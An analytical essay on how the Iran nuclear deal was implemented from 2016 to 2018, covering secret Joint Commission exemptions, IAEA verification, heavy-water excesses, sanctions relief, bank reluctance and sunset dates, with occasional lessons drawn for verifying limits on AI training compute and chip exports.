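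On 1 September 2016 Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, reported that the Commission had used these powers in secret before Implementation Day. A senior official had told them that some Iranian facilities would otherwise have missed the deal's limits on that day. They described these concessions:

- **Low-enriched uranium in waste.** The Commission left uranium in solid waste, liquid waste and sludge out of the 300-kilogram cap. It did the same for some uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent that it judged unrecoverable from contaminated laboratory equipment.
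- **Hot cells.** These are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, and a large one can be used to separate plutonium. The deal limited new and existing cells to 6 cubic metres unless the Commission approved a larger one. It approved 19.
- **Heavy water.** Iran could ship any excess over 130 tonnes abroad and keep ownership of it there until it found a buyer.

The Obama administration rejected the report. A White House official told the Jerusalem Post that it was "completely false" to suggest that relief had begun before Iran met its commitments (*White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*). State Department spokesman John Kirby said that Iran had never exceeded 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium "usable" for further enrichment (State Department, 2016). A reporter read him the text of the deal, which covers uranium hexafluoride "or the equivalent in other chemical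 forms" and does not contain the word "usable". Kirby denied that the Commission had granted any "exceptions" or loosened any commitment, but he would not answer repeated questions about "exemptions".

*In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, by Albright and Stricker, offers a possible explanation for the wording. Before publishing, they asked officials which term to use, and the officials told them to write "exemptions" rather than "exceptions".

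Governments published the decisions that December. The IAEA's *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) circulated eight documents at the EU's request. Iran's foreign ministry posted seven the same day to head off "baseless reports" in the Western media, according to *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016), by the state news agency IRNA. In *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Bauer and Clawson (2017) counted four documents that gave Iran concessions beyond the text of the deal. They accepted that the concessions might be minor and justifiable, but asked why the parties had then kept them secret.

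The texts support the main factual claims in the September report. The JCPOA's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) approves 19 hot cells at sites in Tehran and Karaj for making medical or industrial isotopes. Five of them are also approved for examining irradiated material. Based on the dimensions in the text, the cells ranged in volume from about 9 to about 47 cubic metres. The approval depended on the IAEA continuing to verify how Iran used the cells, but the Commission described only those five as already declared to the IAEA and under its monitoring.

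The JCPOA Joint Commission's heavy-water decision is also dated 14 January 2016, two days before the IAEA's report. By then Iran and the powers all wanted Implementation Day to go ahead, and a body that decides by consensus is unlikely to refuse when its members share a goal. The decisions may still have been right, but no member had much reason to argue for a stricter reading.

The Commission did not describe its decisions as exemptions. It called its heavy water decision, for example, "a common understanding of the scope of the relevant commitments". On that view Iran met every limit, because the parties had agreed what the limits meant. The IAEA then measured Iran's stocks using those definitions. So the White House could say Iran had completed every step, while Albright and Stricker said it had needed help to do so.

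### Whether "unusable" uranium should count

The uranium cap is where the disagreement matters most, and some later figures help to settle it. The cap of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride equals 202.8 kilograms of uranium, since the rest of the weight is fluorine. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, set out the IAEA's count for February 2017:

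- 101.7 kilograms of uranium counted against the cap
- 99.9 kilograms stuck in the equipment of a plant at Esfahan that had once turned enriched uranium into oxide powder
- an amount in exempted waste that the IAEA did not report, and which the two authors crudely estimated at 50 to 100 kilograms

Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium was 201.6 kilograms excluding the waste, barely under the cap, but roughly 250 to 300 kilograms including it, a quarter to a half more than the text of the deal seems to allow.

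Iran had trouble with the Esfahan material well before then. In February 2016 it told the IAEA that it could recover 20 to 40 kilograms from the plant's process lines, and the IAEA counted this against the cap. That July, Russia's envoy in Vienna said of the uranium left in pipes and other equipment, "What has been discovered exceeds the allowed limit of 300 kilograms." Seven weeks later, Kirby said that Iran had never been over the limit. Albright and Stricker had also heard from two sources that Iran was over the limit, and they suggested that Iran might later have lowered its estimate of the uranium in the plant.

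The Commission dealt with the plant in January 2017, this time in public. Under the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017), Iran would run depleted uranium through the equipment until what came out was no more enriched than natural uranium. The uranium left inside would then count as unrecoverable, provided that for 15 years Iran built no facility to recover it. During the flushing, for at most 120 days, none of the uranium in the equipment would count against the cap. This was a better decision than the one on waste, because it relied on a test the IAEA could check instead of an opinion about what was recoverable.

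The argument for not counting such uranium toward the cap is that the cap was meant to keep Iran far from a bomb, and uranium in sludge cannot go into a centrifuge. Albright and Stricker replied that separating it is usually straightforward chemistry, and that a government racing for a weapon would make an effort that no commercial operator would. They also worried about setting a precedent, since Iran was already asking for more exemptions.

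They were right about the wording and the secrecy, but the danger was small. The Arms Control Association estimated that a full 300-kilogram stock was about a quarter of what one weapon would need. On that basis, the exempted waste was between 6 and 12 percent of a weapon's worth, in an inconvenient form. The administration would have had a good case if it had made it openly. Its denials, followed by publication less than four months later, made the concession look larger than it was.

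A cap on training compute would raise the same sort of question. The parties would have to decide whether to count computing used to adjust a finished model, generate training data with an older model, or run experiments the developer abandoned. They will not foresee every case, so somebody must have the power to rule on the rest. Judging from the Iran deal, it would be better to publish each ruling as it is made, and to make the rulings well before relief depends on them.

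### Returning reactor fuel five kilograms at a time

One of the Commission's decisions has a much more promising design. Iran ran a research reactor in Tehran on uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent and had a stock of unfinished fuel plates. Under the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (24 December 2015), Iran sent the plates abroad and could get them back in batches of no more than 5 kilograms of uranium oxide.

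Iran could ask for the first batch of uranium right after Implementation Day. To get another, it had to turn the previous batch into finished fuel or targets and irradiate them, which makes the uranium harder to handle and recover. The IAEA would check this and notify the Commission and the states involved in the shipment. The fuel also had to stay above a set level of radioactivity for 15 years.

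The first batch reached Iran on 4 February 2017. Albright and Stricker complained that the required radioactivity was too low to be much of an obstacle to a state trying to move quickly. A higher requirement would not have changed the procedure, which has several strengths. Iran could misuse at most one small batch at a time. Refusing to send more required no sanctions or vote, because another country held the rest of the material. The IAEA did the same task for each batch, so it could get better at it.

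This is the closest the Iran deal came to relaxing a nuclear restriction in verified stages. It involved a few kilograms of fuel, and neither side had much at stake politically, so it is weak evidence about whether rivals would accept the same terms for something valuable.

### The reports from 2016 to 2018

After Implementation Day the IAEA reported every quarter. In February 2016 it found 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, no enrichment above 3.67 percent, no uranium at Fordow, and all the surplus centrifuges still in storage. Tariq Rauf reviewed the 2016 reports in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He writes that Iran kept to its limits that year apart from two small excesses of heavy water. He also notes that the IAEA repeatedly described its evaluation of possible undeclared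 material and activities as "ongoing". It had therefore not reached the broader conclusion.

Outsiders could check less of Iran's compliance than before. Bauer and Clawson, both at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, complained that the IAEA had stopped publishing Iran's monthly production of enriched uranium and the size of its stockpile. The IAEA's February 2017 report restored some of the detail, after the Joint Commission published its decisions.

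#### Too much heavy water

The heavy-water limit was the only one that Iran plainly exceeded, and it did so twice in 2016. On 17 February the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes against the limit of 130. Inspectors had sealed 20 tonnes for export a few days earlier, and that shipment had left Iran by 24 February. Amano raised his concerns with Iran on 2 November, and on 8 November the IAEA measured 130.1 tonnes. Iran shipped out 11 tonnes on 19 November, and the IAEA verified the quantity at its destination on 6 December.

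Iran exceeded the heavy-water limit by 0.7 percent and 0.1 percent and did not hide either excess. The Arak reactor that would have used the water no longer had a core. But the cause was predictable. Albright and Stricker estimated that the heavy-water plant was making about 25 tonnes a year, though its nominal capacity was 16. Iran had to export about 2 tonnes a month to stay under the limit, and buyers were scarce.

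The United States bought 32 tonnes of Iran's heavy water for $8.6 million, partly to show other buyers that it was sound. Russia paid for some with natural uranium, and in February 2017 the IAEA verified that about 125 tonnes of uranium had arrived in Iran. Albright and Stricker argued that these payments rewarded Iran for overproducing, and that heavy water Iran still owned in Oman should count toward its stockpile. By their count, Iran had 135.2 tonnes in February 2017, with 124.2 at home and 11 in Oman.

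The US government was reluctant to call Iran's 100-kilogram excess of heavy water a violation. "I'm not sure whether that constitutes a formal violation," the State Department's Mark Toner told reporters in November 2016. The deal's formal remedy was a dispute process that could end with the return of UN sanctions. No government wanted to start that over such a small excess, and the deal offered no milder penalty. A limit on training compute would need a small, automatic penalty for small overshoots, since developers will often slightly misestimate how much compute a training run needs.

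#### Access to military sites

Iran had refused inspectors entry to Parchin for years, and the deal set a deadline for such disputes. The IAEA could request access to an undeclared site if it suspected secret nuclear work there and Iran's explanation did not satisfy it. The IAEA and Iran then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to settle the concern. If they failed, the members of the Joint Commission had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it. Critics attacked this 24-day procedure.

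The Commission could settle these disputes without consensus, by five of its eight votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five, so Iran, China and Russia could not have kept inspectors out of a site by voting together.

Critics said that 24 days was long enough for Iran to clean up a site. What happened at Parchin partly supports them. Iran had more than three years to clean up there, and sampling still found two uranium particles. But the explosives chamber was gone, and the IAEA never established what Iran had done with it. A 24-day deadline therefore seems adequate for catching work with uranium but weak for catching explosives tests or computer modelling, which leave less evidence.

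The procedure does not seem to have been properly tested before the United States withdrew in May 2018. Albright and Stricker reported in March 2017 that the IAEA had not returned to Parchin. It had wanted to visit Sharif University, which had links to past undeclared work, but had apparently accepted answers from Iran instead. Albright and Stricker doubted that inspectors had visited any military site and found no sign that the IAEA was checking the deal's bans on weapons-related research. Iran had often refused visits to military sites, and they thought the IAEA might be reluctant to ask for them.

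The State Department believed the IAEA was comfortable with the access it had. The IAEA reported making visits under the Additional Protocol but did not say where. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had no good reason to ask for access to military sites or wanted to avoid a confrontation. Either way, the vote meant to compel Iran to grant access could not be used until the IAEA made a request. Designers of future agreements might do better to require a minimum number of such visits each year, so that asking for one is routine and does not look like an accusation.

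#### Buying nuclear goods

The deal also set up a channel through which states had to seek approval before selling Iran sensitive nuclear goods. A working group of the Commission had up to 30 working days to review each proposal. If nobody objected, the proposal went to the Security Council with a recommendation to approve it. By July 2016 the channel had received one application, which the applicant had withdrawn. Bauer and Clawson could not tell whether Iran was buying little or buying elsewhere. There was no clear way to report purchases outside the channel, and the UN panel that used to investigate them had disbanded on Implementation Day. An export scheme for AI chips that recorded only requests for permission would also miss sales made without asking.

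#### The verdicts

Supporters and critics disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests. In August 2018, three months after the US withdrew, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that Iran "has continued to comply". Albright and Stricker wrote in 2017 that Iran was either not fully complying or "pushing the envelope". They mentioned allegations that Iran had used quality tests as cover for spinning more centrifuges than the deal allowed. They also argued that the IAEA should leave judgments about compliance to governments.

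Clawson's later view is telling because he had been among those asking for more evidence. In 2025 he and Richard Nephew, a former State Department official, wrote in the Washington Institute's *What Nuclear Restrictions Would Be Required for a Viable Iran-Israel Ceasefire?* that 2015 to 2018, when the United States was in the deal, was the only period in which observers recorded "a clear, documented history of Iranian compliance".

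That is the better-supported verdict for Iran's declared facilities. Inspectors there found that Iran had a tenth of a tonne too much heavy water, and they promptly confirmed that it had exceeded the enrichment limit in July 2019, as the UK Foreign Office's *Joint E3/High Representative statement on the Iran nuclear deal* records. The evidence about undeclared work is much thinner. The IAEA found nothing alarming but did not claim to have finished looking. A week before the US withdrawal, the IAEA (2018) was still restating its 2015 assessment of the weapons work.

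The United States also had its own certification. The 2015 law that gave Congress a 60-day review of the deal required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was fully implementing it, and that suspending sanctions was proportionate to the steps Iran had taken and vital to US national security. The Obama administration certified this, as did the Trump administration in April and July 2017. In October 2017 President Trump declined, relying on the condition about proportionate relief, so he did not need to show that Iran had broken any limit.

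## How much economic benefit Iran received

In October 2017, President Trump objected that Iran had received too much sanctions relief for what it had done. Iran's government had been complaining for more than a year that it had received too little. Both could cite real figures, because lifting a sanction in law does not by itself deliver the economic benefit.

Authorities can lift a legal restriction in a day by repealing a rule or no longer applying it, as the UN, the EU and the United States did on 16 January 2016. But Iran benefited in practice only when a refinery bought its oil, a bank moved a payment or a company built a plant. Private firms outside Iran made most of those decisions, and no party to the deal had promised to make them act.

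### Oil recovered faster than everything else

The figures below come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) annual review of Iran's economy, *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018), which the IMF completed two months before the United States withdrew from the deal. Iran's financial year ends on 20 March, so 2015/16 includes the first nine weeks of relief, and the last column is partly an estimate.

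| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil output (million barrels a day) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Crude oil exports (million barrels a day) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Oil and gas export earnings ($ billion) | 26.9 | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| Economic growth (percent) | -1.6 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Growth outside oil (percent) | -3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average inflation (percent) | 11.9 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Unemployment (percent) | 11.0 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
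| Net foreign direct and equity investment ($ billion) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Official foreign reserves ($ billion) | 128.4 | 120.7 | 111.7 |

Iran's oil industry did better than forecasters expected because it had idle wells and willing customers. In January 2016 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) predicted output of almost 3.6 million barrels a day in 2017, and Iran produced 3.8 million. Exports were still about 2.4 million barrels a day in the first four months of 2018, according to the EIA's *Iran has produced and exported less crude oil since sanctions announcement* (2018). Iran's crude exports rose by about a million barrels a day between 2015/16 and 2017/18. At its average 2017/18 price of $47 a barrel, the increase was worth about $17 billion a year, or about 4 percent of the economy, a large benefit that Iran would not have had without the deal.

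The economic benefit of sanctions relief did not spread far. By the IMF's figures, oil accounted for nearly 10 of the 12.5 percentage points of growth in 2016/17. Oil production employs few people, and unemployment rose that year. Inflation fell to single digits, but most of the fall from its June 2013 peak of 45 percent came before the relief, and the IMF credited cheaper food and prudent policy. Average incomes were still where they had been a decade earlier.

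Some of the disappointment came from low oil prices rather than sanctions. Prices had collapsed in 2014, and the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017) estimated that Iran lost $166 billion in revenue to lower prices, nearly as much as the $185 billion it lost to sanctions. Both figures include projections for later years.

Iran's reserves, shown in the last row of the table, fell by almost $17 billion in two years even though it exported far more than it imported. This was partly because Iran had trouble bringing home the money it earned. Its trade credit to foreigners, which is largely what customers owed it, grew by about $14 billion in 2016/17 and $27 billion in 2017/18. The IMF attributed this to the difficulty of transferring export earnings from some trading partners. Heavy imports and capital flight also reduced reserves.

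Foreign investment lagged furthest. The value of projects that Iran approved rose almost fivefold in 2016, but little of the money arrived. Large projects take years to spend their budgets, so a slow start was normal, but the IMF also found that uncertainty was making investment arrive more slowly than anticipated. Iran generally gained more from deals that foreign companies could complete in weeks than from those that required them to leave money in the country for years.

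### Why the estimates of frozen money ran from $30 billion to $150 billion

Politicians argued more about the released assets than about any other part of the sanctions relief. In July 2015 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, said about $30 billion would become usable, and two days later a senior member of parliament said $130 billion. The Middle East news site Al-Monitor (2015) broke down Iran's foreign holdings and found that both figures could be correct.

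| Holding | Amount | Position after relief |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank deposits frozen since 2012 | $23 billion | Usable |
| Government oil money in India | About $7 billion | Usable |
| Government money in China | $22 billion | Pledged against Chinese finance for Iranian projects |
| Central bank money placed in oil projects | $25–35 billion | Already committed |
| Iranian banks' deposits abroad | $15 billion | Released, but to the banks |
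| Iranian companies' and citizens' deposits | Up to $10 billion | Released, but to their owners |

The table totals a little over $100 billion. Adding the central bank's gold and the assets that the United States had frozen brings the total to about $130 billion, but the deal was unlikely to release the US-frozen assets. Some of those freezes dated back to the 1979 revolution (Fortune, 2015).

The US government's figure was in between. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told Congress that $115 billion was "theoretically available" and that Iran would have access to $56 billion, according to The Washington Times (2016). The first two rows of the table total $30 billion, and adding the last two brings the total to $55 billion. So Lew was probably also counting money that belonged to Iranian banks, firms and citizens, while Seif counted only what the state controlled.

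Three days after Implementation Day, central bank chief Seif announced that Iran would receive $32 billion in unfrozen assets, with $28 billion going to the central bank and $4 billion to the treasury (RFE/RL, *Central Bank Chief Says Iran To Receive $32 Billion In Unfrozen Assets*). The IMF later put the amount released at about $30 billion. Neither account supports critics' figure of $150 billion, which Elizabeth Rosenberg, a former Treasury adviser, mentioned to the radio station KUNR (2016).

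Even the $28 billion was not new income for the government, as Patrick Clawson explained in The Washington Institute's *Iran's 'Frozen' Assets*. When Iran sold oil to Asia, the national oil company exchanged the dollars for rials at the central bank and distributed the rials, mostly to the government. The government had therefore spent the proceeds years before. Releasing the dollars let the central bank pay for imports and defend the currency, but added nothing to the budget. Clawson thought the Obama administration had exaggerated how much it had frozen and the deal's critics had exaggerated how much the deal would unfreeze.

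### Why large banks stayed away

Foreign trade depends on correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account with another to make payments abroad. Sanctions had cut most of Iran's correspondent links. After they ended, SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks, and by late 2016 they had relationships with about 238 foreign banks, up from 26 a year earlier but still only half the 2006 number. The new partners were small and medium-sized, and the big European banks that finance aircraft and gas fields did not return.

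The main legal obstacle was a US ban on processing dollar payments involving Iran, which the deal left in place. If an Italian refinery bought Iranian oil priced in dollars, its bank would normally settle the payment through an account at a bank in New York, a step called dollar clearing. US primary sanctions barred the New York bank from taking part because it was American, and a foreign bank that routed the payment there could be punished for causing the breach. Iran tried to get around the ban by selling more of its oil in euros, but much of world trade is conducted in dollars.

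Banks knew that a sanctions mistake could be expensive. US authorities had fined foreign banks about $15 billion since 2010 over sanctions, money laundering and terrorist finance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Banks cannot invest in Iran without US guarantees*. BNP Paribas alone paid $8.9 billion in 2014 over dealings with Iran, Cuba and Sudan. A bank earning 1 percent on $1 billion of Iranian trade a year would make $10 million. A fine like BNP's is 890 times that, so the business would lose money on average if the chance of such a fine were more than about one in 900 each year, and few compliance departments could have assured their boards that the risk was lower.

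Part of the risk was that it was often unclear who owned an Iranian company. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, stayed under US sanctions. Adam Szubin, the Treasury official in charge of enforcement, had warned in October 2015 that foreigners who knowingly dealt with IRGC companies risked "the most draconian sanctions in our toolkit", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. The US could also impose new sanctions. The Treasury sanctioned eleven people and organisations over Iran's missile programme on 17 January 2016, the day after the main relief began, according to Davenport's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*.

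Iran's banks would have put off cautious partners even without American law. Their average capital had fallen to 4.9 percent of risk-weighted assets by June 2017, more than 11 percent of their loans were not being repaid, and the banking system was losing money overall. Iran was also still working through an action plan from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering. The task force suspended its countermeasures against Iran in June 2016, but only for twelve months.

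Another factor was the fear that sanctions would return. The relief depended on short US waivers, and in December 2016 Congress extended the Iran Sanctions Act for ten years. The rial fell sharply in the weeks after the November 2016 US election, which the IMF attributed to seasonal factors and uncertainty over sanctions. *A Withdrawal 'Grace Period' Can Revive the Iran Nuclear Deal*, an article in The National Interest, cites academic research identifying this fear as a key reason that banks avoided Iran before the US withdrawal. Several of the largest banks had already turned Iran down six months before the election, so the election cannot have been the original cause of their reluctance. It gave them another reason to stay away, and it probably mattered more to industrial companies, which had been more willing to sign deals.

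### Two hundred aircraft and a gas field

The United States had promised to make an exception to its primary sanctions by licensing sales of passenger aircraft to Iran, whose airlines were flying old and poorly maintained fleets. Boeing needed these licences, and so did Airbus, because its aircraft contain American parts.

The US Treasury issued the first licences for aircraft sales to Iran in September 2016, eight months after Implementation Day. Iran Air ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and 80 from Boeing that December, and 20 smaller ones from ATR the following April. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, Airbus had delivered three, ATR eight and Boeing none.

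The delivery of only 11 out of 200 aircraft somewhat overstates the failure, because manufacturers have long waiting lists and Boeing had not planned to deliver any before 2018. But financing was a problem throughout. Few banks or leasing companies would lend for an aircraft that might become impossible to service or recover. In November 2016 the House of Representatives voted to stop the Treasury from licensing such finance. The bill never became law, but lenders could see that a new Congress and president might block the financing. The US government kept its specific promise to issue licences, but Iran still received very few aircraft.

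The same caution affected Total, a French oil company that wanted to invest in Iranian gas. In 2017 it delayed its decision on developing phase 11 of South Pars, the huge offshore field that Iran shares with Qatar, until it could see whether the new US administration would renew the waivers. It signed the contract that July, taking 50.1 percent, with 30 percent going to the China National Petroleum Corporation and the rest to an Iranian company. The first stage was to cost about $2 billion. Iran had rewritten its standard oil contract to attract foreign companies, but by spring 2018 it had signed only two contracts under the new terms, this one and a smaller one with a Russian firm.

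In May 2018 Total announced that it would leave its project in Iran unless Washington gave it a specific exemption, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that Americans held over 30 percent of its shares. Ten months into a twenty-year contract, it had spent less than €40 million on the project. This small sum suggests that Total had kept its exposure low while the politics were unsettled.

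### Reassurance without guarantees

Sanctions relief was arriving slowly, so the Obama administration tried to reassure European banks. On 12 May 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London, including executives from Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Barclays and BNP Paribas. He told reporters that the rules were clear and that banks with doubts should ask the Treasury's sanctions office. "It really shouldn't be complicated," he said, as quoted by Torbati and Schectman (2016) in *For European banks, U.S. assurances on Iran come with asterisks*. After the meeting, Standard Chartered and Société Générale said they had no plans to resume business with Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry*.

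HSBC's answer was the most damaging because it came from Stuart Levey, the bank's chief legal officer, who had earlier run the US Treasury's campaign against Iranian finance. He wrote the next day that private companies were "still responsible for managing" their own risk, whatever sanctions governments lifted (quoted in GBH's *John Kerry's Awkward Push for Investment in Iran*, 2016). HSBC had paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle a US money-laundering case that involved Iran.

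A week later the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU promised that they would "not stand in the way of permitted business activity with Iran" (DW's *US and Europe greenlight business with Iran* (2016)). Under guidance the US Treasury revised in October 2016, foreign banks could handle dollar payments connected with Iran as long as nothing passed through the US financial system. The guidance also meant that dealing with an unlisted Iranian company in which a listed person held a minority stake would not automatically bring sanctions.

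These clarifications helped explain what was legal, but the banks had asked for watertight guarantees that the Justice Department would not prosecute them, and Kerry could not or would not get those. While he was urging banks to do business with Iran, the Treasury was still warning them about the remaining sanctions. Nor could any official bind the next administration. The banks had considered the risk over the next few years, and their caution proved justified in May 2018, when the United States withdrew from the deal.

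### Nobody certified the benefit

Iranian officials argued that the United States had not done enough. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif told The New Yorker in April 2016 that "the United States needs to do way more," and he wanted Washington to tell European banks that dealing with Iran would not cost them. Iran also took its complaints to the Joint Commission. According to Rauf, the Commission reviewed nuclear and sanctions issues together in July 2016, and all sides reaffirmed their commitment to the deal. In January 2017, Iran raised the extension of the Iran Sanctions Act with the Commission, and the United States assured Iran that the extension did not affect sanctions relief.

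The United States replied that it had done what the text required. Stephen Mull, the State Department's coordinator for the deal, told the Senate in May 2016 that "the JCPOA has been implemented by all participants". He was right about the specific commitments, since Washington had issued the waivers, removed the names and published the guidance. Iran relied on vaguer wording, in which the United States promised "best efforts in good faith" to prevent interference with Iran's "full benefit" from the lifting of sanctions. A government can keep a promise of best efforts even if those efforts fail, so Iran had grounds to complain but a weak case that the United States had broken the deal.

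The complaints procedure had the same gap. Annex IV set up a sanctions working group, which Iran could ask to review any sanction it believed was blocking its relief. But no sanction required Société Générale to refuse Iranian business, and the working group had no power over the bank's own decision to do so.

Inspectors measured Iran's nuclear activity very well. They counted centrifuges, weighed uranium, and installed a device at Natanz that used gamma rays to check the enrichment level of the gas in the pipes around the clock. For the economic relief, President Rouhani told the Supreme Leader that his own government would "precisely and seriously monitor" it. Iran therefore judged its own benefit, and the powers had no reason to accept its judgment. The IMF's reports were the closest to a neutral account, but nothing in the deal depended on them.

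The shortfall probably weakened support for the deal inside Iran, though the effect is easy to overstate. Iran's own representative on the IMF's board wrote in March 2018 that the "dividend" had been "so far small and uncertain", strong language from a government that was defending the agreement. The National Interest article calls domestic support "brittle" without serious economic gains. It cites the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who insisted that relief must exist "in practice" and not merely "on paper", but he was speaking in 2021, after the US withdrawal had changed the argument. In May 2017, well after the disappointment had set in, voters re-elected Rouhani, who had staked his presidency on the deal. Protests over the economy spread through several cities that winter, but failing credit institutions and high youth unemployment were also reasons for anger. Apart from the two small excesses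 of heavy water in 2016, the government kept to the nuclear limits until a year after the United States left.

A later agreement could certify benefits as well as obligations, but the measures would need careful choosing. Tying Iran's nuclear steps to its growth rate would have been a mistake, since growth also depended on the oil price and on how Iran ran its banks. A fairer measure would have been what the powers could deliver, such as a working payment channel or a set sum of oil money transferred each quarter, much like the interim deal's instalments. Gary Samore, a former Obama official, suggested insuring companies against the return of sanctions. The National Interest article proposes one or two years' notice before any return of sanctions that Iran had not caused, to give firms time for an orderly exit.

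The benefit might be easier to check in an agreement on AI training than it was in Iran's case. If a country accepted inspectors in its data centres in return for advanced chips, the export licence would be the legal relief and the installed chips would be the actual benefit. A manufacturer or shipping insurer might still hold back, as the banks did with Iran. But the inspectors would already be counting the country's chips to enforce the limit, so they could tell whether the promised ones had arrived.

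## The expiry dates on the nuclear limits

While Iran complained that sanctions relief was arriving too slowly, the deal's critics in Washington and Jerusalem worried that the limits on Iran's nuclear programme would end too soon. Almost every limit had a sunset clause, meaning it would end on a set date unless the parties agreed to keep it.

### The schedule

Each period in Annex I of the deal starts on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, unless otherwise specified. The IR-1 is Iran's oldest centrifuge model, and the IR-6 and IR-8 are its most advanced.

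| Length | Ends | Limit or duty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | January 2024 | No manufacture of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges except for testing. After that, up to 200 of each a year, at first without rotors |
| 8½ years | July 2024 | Tests of the IR-6 and IR-8 in small groups only. After that, up to 30 machines of each |
| 10 years | January 2026 | No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all IR-1s; no work on other enrichment methods, such as lasers; no new centrifuge prototypes without the Joint Commission's approval |
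| 15 years | January 2031 | No enrichment above 3.67 percent; no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium; enrichment only at Natanz; no nuclear material at Fordow; no reprocessing; no uranium or plutonium metal; no new heavy water reactors; daily access for inspectors at Natanz; the 24-day procedure for disputed sites |
| 20 years | January 2036 | IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows |
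| 25 years | January 2041 | IAEA monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate |
| No end date | None | No work on designing a nuclear explosive device; early notice to the IAEA of new nuclear facilities; export of all spent fuel from the rebuilt Arak reactor; the Additional Protocol, if Iran ratified it |

The limits on centrifuges would end first, the limits on enriched uranium five years later, and the monitoring of centrifuge parts and uranium ore last. This order makes sense because a state that wants to enrich in secret needs both parts and uranium, and inspectors who watch both supplies may notice a diversion even after the caps have ended. The schedule was weakest in January 2031, when the caps on enrichment level and stockpile size would end along with the inspectors' right to daily access at Natanz and the deadline for settling disputes over undeclared sites.

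Published guides to these dates contain some errors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) lists the channel for approving nuclear purchases among the 25-year measures, but it depended on the Security Council resolution that was due to end in October 2025. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* places the start of IR-6 and IR-8 manufacture in July 2024, six months later than Annex I does. Iran accepted the ban on reprocessing spent fuel for 15 years and said only that it "does not intend" to reprocess after that, though some defenders of the deal called the ban permanent.

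### The unpublished plan for years eleven to thirteen

The *Iran Deal Timeline* from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, mistakenly shows no limit on the number of centrifuges at Natanz after ten years. This was a natural reading of the published text, but Annex I also required Iran to follow a long-term enrichment plan that it would submit to the IAEA, and the parties kept this plan secret. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016. Two weeks later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reproduced its sections.

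Under the plan, Iran would start replacing its IR-1s in January 2026 with two better models, the IR-2m and the IR-4. By the end of year 13, in January 2029, it would have 2,500 to 3,500 of them. It would also run one full cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and one of up to 84 IR-8s.

The exact number of IR-2m and IR-4 machines depended on how well they worked. Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units (SWU) per year, and an IR-1 manages about one. If the new machines achieved 3.6 SWU or less, Iran could install 3,500, and if they achieved 5 or more, it could install 2,500. Between those two values, the number fell in proportion as performance rose:

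3,500 × 3.6 = 12,600 SWU a year

2,500 × 5 = 12,500 SWU a year

The parties were therefore limiting total capacity rather than the number of machines. The IAEA would measure the centrifuges' performance, and the permitted number would change every eight months if the measurements had changed. But the formula stopped adjusting at 5 SWU per machine. If Iran had built a machine that achieved 6, it could still have installed 2,500 and reached 15,000 SWU a year. The institute pointed out that this rewarded Iran for making its centrifuges spin faster. A limit on AI training that counted chips would have the same weakness, because chips improve.

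The plan relaxed the limits in stages, with specific numbers. The IAEA was to confirm every year that Iran had not expanded faster than planned, but nobody was to judge whether the next expansion was safe. The institute also worried that Iran, which called the plan a "voluntary commitment", might change it unilaterally and leave the other parties with no clear response.

### How quickly breakout time would have fallen

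The US government estimated that, under the full limits, Iran would need 12 months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb (its breakout time). Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, calculated 12.4 months, assuming, as the US Department of Energy did, that Iran would bring only IR-1 centrifuges back from storage. They estimated seven to eight months if Iran also reinstalled its 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges.

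The lower figure seems more realistic, since a government racing for a bomb would probably use its better machines. Iran brought back a cascade of IR-2ms soon after it began breaking the limits in July 2019. Even so, seven months was much longer than the two to three months before the deal.

The institute's estimate for January 2029 is a simple calculation. It added the planned capacity of the IR-2m and IR-4 machines to that of the two advanced cascades:

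12,500 + 975 + 1,092 = 14,567 SWU a year

This is about three times the 4,500 to 5,060 SWU of the early years, so the institute divided the official breakout time of 12 months by three and got four months. A year earlier, it had estimated six months based on talks with US and European officials. It acknowledged that simple scaling can underestimate breakout times, but thought four months was more realistic given the new data. It also thought Iran might have trouble getting the IR-4, IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges to work well.

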